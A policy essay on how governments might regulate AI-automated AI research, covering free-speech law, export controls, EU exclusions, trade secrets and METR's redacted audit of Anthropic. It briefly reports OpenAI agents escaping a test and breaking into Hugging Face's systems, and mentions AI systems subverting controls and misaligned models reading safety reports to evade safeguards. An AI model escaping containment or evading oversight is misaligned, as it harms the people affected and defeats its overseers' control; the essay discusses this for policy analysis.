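Whether a law would make exaggerated claims more credible depends on who decides which models and companies it covers. Suppose a statute copied Anthropic's threshold and applied to any developer that expected AI to double its rate of progress. A company could then get onto an official list by making a confident forecast, like the one Anthropic made for its own policy on 10 November. It could show investors the listing even though the government had not checked the forecast.

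If an independent body made the measurement, a company that had exaggerated would risk public embarrassment. Required reports would also let sceptics such as Riedl and Giansiracusa compare a company's figures with what it tells investors. The worry about certification is therefore a reason to prefer outside measurement to a company's own assessment, and it counts against a law that opens by declaring the danger established, but it is a poor argument against gathering information.

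### Rules that companies want and rules they oppose

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it should control. A week later, Amodei defended the company's policy record in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

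Anthropic has asked for stricter rules over time. For years it mainly supported transparency laws. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers of models capable of catastrophic harm to test them, show how they had reduced the risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act. Amodei wanted independent auditors to have what SiliconANGLE (2026) described as an effective veto. In November he proposed letting the government block internal training and deployment as well as public releases. He also suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors.

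Anthropic's June proposal includes revenue and spending thresholds aimed at very large developers, which should spare most small firms. Amodei has defended the $500 million revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws on the same grounds. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute how much these exemptions help them. A large customer might ask a small supplier for the same safety documents the law requires of the supplier's bigger rivals. Fixed costs would also take a larger share of revenue from firms that had just reached the threshold than from the largest developers. If audits and testing cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million and 0.04% from one with $50 billion.

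The waiting period, by contrast, would fall hardest on the company with the best model, which would have to delay using it for research while rivals caught up. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest this. An industry-wide slowdown would suit the leaders better, because companies would keep roughly the same positions. Anthropic came close to acknowledging this in June, when it wrote that a pause by one company would change which company led.

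Anthropic generally supports oversight of frontier AI development but resists measures that would halt it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Lifland says he sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the compute that companies spend on AI research. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic refused to back California's S.B. 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions, and that Anthropic's draft federal bill, leaked in October, would weaken state efforts.

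That pattern fits both self-interest and Amodei's stated belief that careful companies should keep building AI because authoritarian states would otherwise get there first. Lawmakers don't need to know which explanation is right. They can ask what each rule would cost a new competitor and change any rule that would cost too much. American drug regulators, for example, already waive the application fee for some small companies submitting their first drug, but still review the drug.

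## The objection from freedom of research and speech

Someone could accept that automated research is dangerous, and that a law on it would be precise and fair to small firms, and still object that governments shouldn't supervise research. On this view, people should be free to investigate whatever they like, and the state should step in only when someone uses the knowledge to do harm. Most science already works this way. For example, chemists may study poisons, but using one to harm someone is a crime.

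Nobody knows what research will find until someone does it, so an official who forbids it can't weigh its benefits against its dangers. Most findings also have many uses, most of them harmless. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, because terrorists and foreign armies could use it to hide their messages. The same science now protects online payments and private conversations.

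The principle is harder to apply to AI research automation, because the research and the use can be the same act. A company that sets thousands of agents to work on a better model is finding out how to build it while building it. The harm could also come before anyone outside the company uses the result, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The principle therefore protects writing and teaching about automated research more clearly than it protects running it. American law makes a similar distinction.

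### Source code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. How it applies to software became a serious question when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had developed as a doctoral student. He had described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export either one. Later rules counted posting such code on the internet as an export unless the author blocked foreign access.

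In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code keeps its protection even though it can also run a machine. The licensing rules had no clear criteria, set no deadline once an application reached the President, and allowed no appeal to a court. The majority added that the government was "intentionally retarding the progress of the flourishing science of cryptography". The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, since most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it.

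This decision is weaker than its fame suggests. The majority stressed that much software is not expressive. Within five months the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before that panel had ruled. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls a 1997 lower-court decision, also in Bernstein's favour, the leading case on encryption, but other courts don't have to follow that decision.

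The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) supports the objection more firmly. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for an electronic copy containing the code. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must then show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

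A court can treat code as speech and still uphold a restriction on it. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs because the ban was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit went further and held, in a case about files for 3D-printing guns, that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The judges set out a five-factor test for distinguishing such code from expressive code, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The party claiming protection has to show that its code is expressive (Everytown Law, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*). In August the losing company, Defense Distributed (2026), asked the Supreme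 Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to be protected, and argued that the appeal courts now disagree.

These precedents fit short programs written by people better than they fit frontier AI. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but not a model's trained parameters. The legal scholar Peter Salib points out that no human writes those parameters and that they are too complex for anyone to interpret.

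Automation may also weaken the claim that the First Amendment protects source code. One of the Bernstein judges joined the majority because programmers use source code to communicate with each other. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, and when one agent writes code for another agent to run, there may be no programmer writing or reading it. Critics can answer that the First Amendment also protects people who receive information, which is central to the argument for protecting AI output in TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). That would cover a report that an agent writes for a researcher, but it would do little to protect code that only machines read.

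### Publishing a result and running an experiment

Suppose a company's AI agents discover a much better way to train models. A court would treat a government order not to publish the method very differently from an order not to use it in a training run.

A government order against publishing research would be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify stopping it.

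The government has won such a case at least once. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge blocked a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act treats information of this kind as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

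Mark and Scher considered whether the government could classify AI research in the same way. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both think classification would be sound policy, so their legal doubts count for more than a critic's would. They note that in 1979 the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does. They found no comparable demonstration for AI and no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. A disputed estimate of r, the returns to research effort, would fall far short of Stewart's standard.

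A requirement to get a licence before publishing is easier to defend than a ban, provided officials follow clear criteria and decide quickly, courts can promptly review refusals, and the government has to justify them. These conditions come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The encryption rules in Bernstein's case did not meet them.

The order against the training run would probably not count as a restriction on speech, because a training run does not communicate anything to an audience. If a court agreed, the government would need only a rational basis for its order. The Supreme Court has said that "rational speculation" without evidence can provide one, so a forecast of an intelligence explosion might be enough.

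Critics reply that nobody can publish the result of an experiment they were not allowed to run. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information are both speech. But in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Court upheld a ban on travel to Cuba even though it stopped an American from learning about the country at first hand. A law that banned experiments to stop anyone from discovering the results would look much more like censorship than one that banned them because they might escape control.

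| What the law restricts | How a court would probably see it | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a research finding, by an outright ban | Prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Publishing without a licence | Licensing of speech | Clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt court review |
| Explaining particular methods, with punishment afterwards | Restriction based on content (strict scrutiny) | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
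| Posting working code because of what it does | Restriction neutral as to content (intermediate scrutiny) | An important interest, and harms that are real |
| Running agents or a training run | Conduct | A rational basis |

A law can survive strict scrutiny, though it is hard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them international law, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help a government restrict AI assistance with biological weapons. They are less sure that it would support restrictions aimed at loss of control, a risk some judges might find too abstract.

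### Vagueness and overbreadth

Vague wording can also make a law unconstitutional. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. The doctrine rests on the right to due process, so it applies to laws about conduct as well as speech. Courts apply it most strictly when a law carries a prison sentence or could deter people from speaking.

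Under First Amendment doctrine, a law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can properly forbid. A ban on publishing papers about neural networks would be far too broad, even though its meaning would be clear. A defendant can also challenge a law as overbroad on behalf of other people, even if the state could lawfully punish the defendant's own conduct.

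The Sanders-Casar bill invites a vagueness challenge because it combines long prison sentences with a phrase as loose as "greatly accelerate", but the challenge might not succeed. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reports that the judges in the gun-file case answered a complaint that New Jersey's law was ambiguous by saying that many criminal statutes are somewhat ambiguous in practice. A legislature can also remove most of the vagueness by setting a numerical threshold. Developers can tell whether a model exceeds 10^26 training operations, even if that threshold may be a poor guide to danger.

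Overbreadth is a bigger threat to rules on sharing research than to rules on conducting it, because courts rarely use the doctrine against laws aimed at conduct. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also made the doctrine harder to use by requiring anyone who challenges a whole law on First Amendment grounds to address the full range of its applications, not just the worst ones. A professor barred from publishing a paper could still challenge the ban as applied to that paper.

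### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already restricted frontier models by licence, though not because of research automation. A Commerce Department letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to disable them. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, so it affected work inside the company as well as sales.

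Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its parameters or source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

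The objections that had succeeded in Bernstein's case could also be raised against this procedure. The letter was confidential, arrived without warning and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the government's supposedly voluntary review of new models as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If a company complies because of that threat, there is no refusal for it to appeal.

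The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns. It complained that models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls, but accepted that the real cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited regulation.

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, went further that month and called for the law to recognise AI development itself as protected expression. That protection would cover the last row of the table as well as the first, so a government would have to meet a much higher standard to stop a training run. Ball had earlier seen signs that the Supreme Court might not agree. His Hyperdimensional article *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* noted that almost every justice in the NetChoice case had doubted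 whether using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that context.

The philosopher Seth Lazar was among those who objected to Ball's proposal. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post, criticises a related claim by the lawyer Preston Byrne that AI models are speech, pointing out that governments already regulate many things that are speech to a similar degree. It also predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use a powerful model, the government would stop companies from training one. Ball's proposal would formally prohibit that too, but the post predicts that officials would work around or ignore any ruling that left them powerless against a serious danger.

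The June order supports the case for proper procedure more strongly than the case for a right to develop AI. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and access to a court would resolve most of the complaints about the order, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the state should not license research at all.

### Europe's research exclusions

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. The research clause isn't limited to universities, so a company could rely on it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice cited Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest.

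The Charter also allows limits on its rights if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Charter itself restricts research by banning the reproductive cloning of human beings. European judges would therefore spend less time than American judges on whether an experiment is speech, and more on whether a less restrictive rule would have worked.

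The AI Act protects researchers more specifically by excluding AI built solely for scientific research and by excluding work done before a product reaches the market. Neither exclusion mentions universities, so companies can use both, although the second does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

Whether the EU AI Act's research exclusions cover a frontier developer's research agents depends on what else the company does with the model. The case for excluding a model is much stronger if the company keeps it for its own research than if it also sells it to customers, because a model it sells has more than one purpose and is already on the market. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the market, so they would not apply to one it keeps for its own research.

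A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the same conclusion. It would exempt models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Supporters of regulation could argue that an agent that builds the next commercial model is essential to that product. This argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it, and a company that did the research in California could also argue that it had put nothing into service in Europe.

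The exclusions are ordinary legislation, so the EU could narrow them without amending the Charter. An amendment requiring safety checks on the largest internal research systems would probably be proportionate, but requiring every laboratory to get permission before training a model would be much harder to defend.

### Research the law already restricts

Supporters of regulation reply that freedom of research has never included a freedom to endanger other people. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Congress then passed a law that led to today's review boards for experiments on people. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register, admit inspectors and have the government screen their staff. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated experiments that combined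 DNA from different organisms, including experiments at Harvard and MIT.

The rules on human subjects are a poor match for AI research. They protect identifiable participants, who can refuse to take part, whereas the people at risk from automated AI research are mostly outsiders who have not been asked for consent. American rules also apply mainly to government-funded research and research supporting applications to sell drugs or medical devices. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so Congress could not regulate it simply by attaching conditions to grants.

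Pathogen research is a much closer comparison. The main danger is to outsiders, an accident can cause harm before anyone publishes anything, and containment is the obvious precaution. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can escape containment too. But regulators can list dangerous pathogens by name because biologists know what they do to people, and nobody can yet produce a similar list of AI experiments. An inspector can also find a freezer full of samples more easily than a copied file, although this matters less at the frontier, where research depends on very large data centres.

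These rules mostly restrict what scientists do in the laboratory and leave them free to publish. In 2012, after months of argument, two journals published experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets, although a US advisory board had at first asked the journals to leave out details. Nuclear weapons are the major exception, but scientists started that secrecy themselves. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept results unpublished before the government required it. One of these results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

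Szilard's example counts against the idea that only the use of knowledge can do harm, but it doesn't show that officials would have chosen the right papers to suppress. The physicists knew which measurement mattered, while AI researchers disagree about whether the decisive advances will come from better algorithms, more compute or something else.

### Which rules are legally exposed

In the United States, rules against publishing AI research would be the most likely to be struck down. Courts would apply their strictest tests to secrecy laws modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, licensing requirements for academic papers and bans on posting training code. A ban on possessing or sharing capable models is also vulnerable if it carries criminal penalties and is loosely worded. Restrictions on releasing open-weight models are harder to predict. The argument that trained parameters are speech is weak,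 but developers often release them together with source code and papers, for which the argument is strong.

Licences for large training runs would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Mark and Scher think courts could uphold approval rules even if they decide that the First Amendment protects AI development, as long as the rules include the safeguards that were missing in Bernstein's case. They add that an agency would need clear authority from Congress, which the Commerce Department may have lacked in June.

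Rules about how a company runs its research are probably the least vulnerable to this objection, because they leave everyone free to write, teach and publish. They include security standards, inspections, tests before internal deployment, waiting periods, limits on compute and a requirement that a named person approve each training run. The caps on recursive self-improvement that California's recommendations would allow are also in this category, if the law defines the term clearly. Another example is the order that four nonprofits requested from a California court in November, which would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The developers may have other defences, but to win on free speech they would have to persuade a judge that running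 an agent is a form of expression.

Reporting duties do not restrict research, but they raise a separate First Amendment question about compelled speech, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) examine in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

A rule on running research could still do some of the damage critics fear if officials used it to punish a company for its opinions, or if scientists avoided a subject because they weren't sure what was legal. The judges in Bernstein found that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves while the export rules were in force. Legislators could reduce this risk by exempting papers, lectures and published source code in the law itself, so that nobody has to go to court to learn whether they are allowed.

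## The objection from trade secrets

A duty to report does not restrict a company's research, but critics argue that a company forced to describe its methods would be giving them to its rivals, or to anyone who broke into the government's files. Those methods could be valuable to others because AI developers compete partly on how well they automate their research.

### What a rival could learn

Suppose a developer discovers that its research agents waste most of their experiments unless a small model screens their ideas first. The discovery might take months and a lot of compute, but a rival could copy it within days of reading a one-sentence description. A patent would be little help, because the application would have to explain the method and outsiders couldn't see whether a rival was using it internally. Companies therefore tend to keep such methods secret.

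*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to disclose more but accepts that some disclosures would hurt them. A detailed account of how a company divides its compute could reveal its research strategy. Information about how its models are related could alert competitors to a new training run well before the release. A description of what its models do inside the company could reveal where in the training process it uses them, or a use that nobody else had thought of.

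Publication could harm the public too. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies might speed up their own automation if they saw a competitor moving much of its compute to internal use. Published reports could then contribute to the acceleration that supporters want to watch for. Details of a company's safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model that read the report, get around them.

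### Methods and quantities

The proposed reports would contain both methods and quantities. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues ask for figures on automation, efficiency and spending, and information on how much compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold back progress. California's Government Operations Agency has made a recommendation on levels of automation. A regulator could record these levels on a scale such as AL0 to AL5.

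*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, and how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions.

| What a company would report | What it reveals | Probable value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI produces | Quantity | Small |
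| Overall level of automation | Quantity | Small, unless the report goes task by task |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | Quantity | Moderate; shows how much improvement is possible |
| Spending on people, experiments and AI researchers | Quantity | Moderate; shows the company's strategy |
| What is holding progress back | Partly method | Large; shows which problems are worth solving |
| How AI takes part in high-stakes decisions | Method, if detailed | Large in detail, small in summary |
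| Incidents involving internal systems | Depends on the detail | Small, though attackers might learn more |

Companies already publish some figures on how much of their work is automated. Anthropic has announced what share of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI has published how much agent work it uses for each day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies publish such figures only sporadically, but it is hard to argue that the share of automated work is a valuable secret when companies publish them at all.

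Other quantities are more sensitive. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it grows about sixfold in a year. A company that reported a twentyfold gain would reveal to its rivals that there was something important to find. They wouldn't know what it was, but they would have good reason to look for it and perhaps to hire the people who had found it.

### What the law protects

American law generally defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Both a recipe and a number can qualify. The law punishes theft and breaches of confidence, but a rival that makes the same discovery independently may use it. A company has no general right to keep its secrets from a regulator. Drug makers, for example, have to tell the Food and Drug Administration how they manufacture a drug, and the agency keeps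 the details confidential.

The Constitution matters most when the government wants to publish information it has collected. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose the company's pesticide research and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

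The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the agency might disclose it, in return for permission to sell its products, so disclosing that data was not a taking. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not block the disclosure.

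A statute on AI research could follow the 1978 law by listing in advance which figures the government would publish. But Monsanto received a valuable permission in exchange for its data, whereas a developer doing internal research currently needs no permission and would get nothing in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The lead opinion did not accept that permission to keep selling a legal product was a fair exchange for the secrets. A licensing law might therefore be a safer basis for publication than a law that only required reports, although it would restrict companies much more.

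A duty to report also compels a company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Because the state was asking for "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyers' own services, the requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

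The Ninth Circuit refused to apply that test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that the requirement would make the companies give opinions on contested political questions and would probably fail strict scrutiny. Keeping reports confidential may not solve the problem, because in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court applied the First Amendment to reports on risks to children that the state would have kept private.

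A count of agents or a sum of money resembles the facts Zauderer had to disclose much more than an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by asking for figures and leaving the interpretation to the regulator. Some risk would remain because the case was about advertising and courts disagree about how far its lenient test extends.

AI laws already protect secrets. The summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The EU's AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to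 request only the data they strictly need.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Both sides can cite METR's work at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

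Anthropic gave METR data on the main stages of training, the compute used in each area, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

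METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

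Readers could still examine METR's analysis of benchmark scores, including how the result changed under different assumptions. They could also read what some employees had said, where redactions affected the conclusions, and why METR thought it might be wrong. But the central estimate relied partly on the hidden evidence, so readers could not check it. Nor could they judge for themselves whether any bottleneck was likely to stop the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

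Critics can point out that Anthropic calls for regulation and invited the evaluators in, yet considered most of the key evidence too valuable to publish. They can argue that a law requiring every developer to publish such evidence would therefore expose real secrets. Supporters can answer that METR saw the evidence and published a useful conclusion without revealing the secrets. They can add that a voluntary arrangement leaves too much to the company. Partway through this one, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

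An earlier exercise suggests that evidence about the speed of research is unusually sensitive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether misaligned agents could cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence that an agent might misbehave can embarrass a developer, but it usually does less to help a rival build a better model than evidence about research speed does.

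Companies can also withhold figures that reveal no method. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Publishing that uncertainty would have revealed very little to rivals about how to train a model, while letting the public know that Anthropic might already have reached the threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later judged this plausible too, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

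### Reporting without full publication

The simplest remedy is for companies to report to the government in confidence. If the reports followed the common federal standard that Pistillo and colleagues want, officials could compare companies without telling any of them what the others were doing. Companies would still have to trust officials to keep the reports secret and their computers secure. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A file describing the research methods of every frontier developer would be an obvious target.

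If reports were confidential, the public could not directly check whether the government had understood the evidence or acted on it. Legislators might not see the evidence either. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. Anthropic's stated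 reason is much weaker against that request, unless the company thinks the committee would leak the report.

Outside auditors could see more than an official reading a report, because they can ask questions and look at the original data. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it lets evaluators in because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, but can show the evidence to people who can publish their conclusions. Such reviews can catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) used private documents to review an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low, although it agreed with that conclusion for other reasons.

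Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check as an auditor because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. During the Anthropic study, one team member was discussing a job with the company, and later declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

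A law could address much of this by accrediting auditors, banning them for some years from taking jobs at the companies they audit, and giving them a right of access that a company cannot withdraw. It could also let a regulator settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic would then have had to persuade the regulator that each missing figure would help a rival. The public would still have to trust the auditor's account of what the remaining secrets showed.

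Another option is to publish only totals or averages for the whole industry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments consider this for figures on spending, compute, high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert controls. This protects secrets poorly when there are few companies. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Averages can also hide a company that is speeding up much more than the rest. If four developers were progressing at their old pace and a fifth had tripled its pace, the average pace would be only 1.4 times the old one. Regulators would need each company's figures even if the public saw only the average.

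Delaying publication protects individual figures better. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could immediately tell auditors and regulators how their internal models are related, and publish the information a short time later. Secrets lose value quickly in a fast-moving field. At the current pace, year-old software would be about a sixth as efficient as the latest version, so a rival would gain much less from a description of it. But the public would learn about an acceleration late, and would miss more the faster research was moving. With a one-year delay, an intelligence explosion could begin and end before the figures were published.

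These remedies suit different kinds of information. Promptly publishing the share of work that is automated would do companies little harm, since some already do it. Companies could give spending and efficiency figures to a regulator at once and publish them later. Auditors could inspect bottlenecks and working methods and publish only their conclusions.

### Secrecy and the complaint that evidence is thin

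Some critics argue both that nobody has proved the danger and that companies should not have to reveal how they automate research. Both claims could be true, but accepting the second would make it almost impossible to answer the first. Only the companies have the spending figures needed for a good estimate of r, and METR's findings about bottlenecks at Anthropic are largely hidden. A company that refused to share such evidence even in confidence could not fairly cite its absence as a reason not to regulate the company.

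Independent sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Nathan Lambert did not redact anything and can judge only the evidence they can see. The hidden evidence might not prove them wrong. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. Supporters of regulation have a similar problem, because they cannot expect a legislature to restrict research based on evidence it is not allowed to read.

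Legislators have ways to read the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could do that without passing a new law. However, it would learn about only one company over a few months, whereas a reporting rule could provide comparable figures from every frontier developer several times a year.

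## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

Nobody can measure the speed of AI research directly, because research has no unit. People instead count lines of code, ask researchers how much faster they are working, or track how quickly finished models improve. These methods give widely different results. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before and that its research was going less than twice as fast, which may both be accurate.

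### Counts of code and automated work

The most familiar figure is the share of code that AI writes, which is now above 90% at Anthropic. This share can rise without anyone getting more done. If Claude wrote the same programs that engineers would have written, and took just as long, its share would be 100% but there would be no speed-up.

In its June essay, Anthropic reported that it was shipping eight times as much code per engineer each quarter as it had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code over its quality. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers ask for programs they would never have written by hand, such as code for a chart they will look at once. AI agents may also need more lines of code than a person would to do the same job.

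Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research. He assumed that each line of code was as good and concise as those written before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Anthropic's own caveat casts doubt on his assumption about quality. Kwa also says that some of his colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

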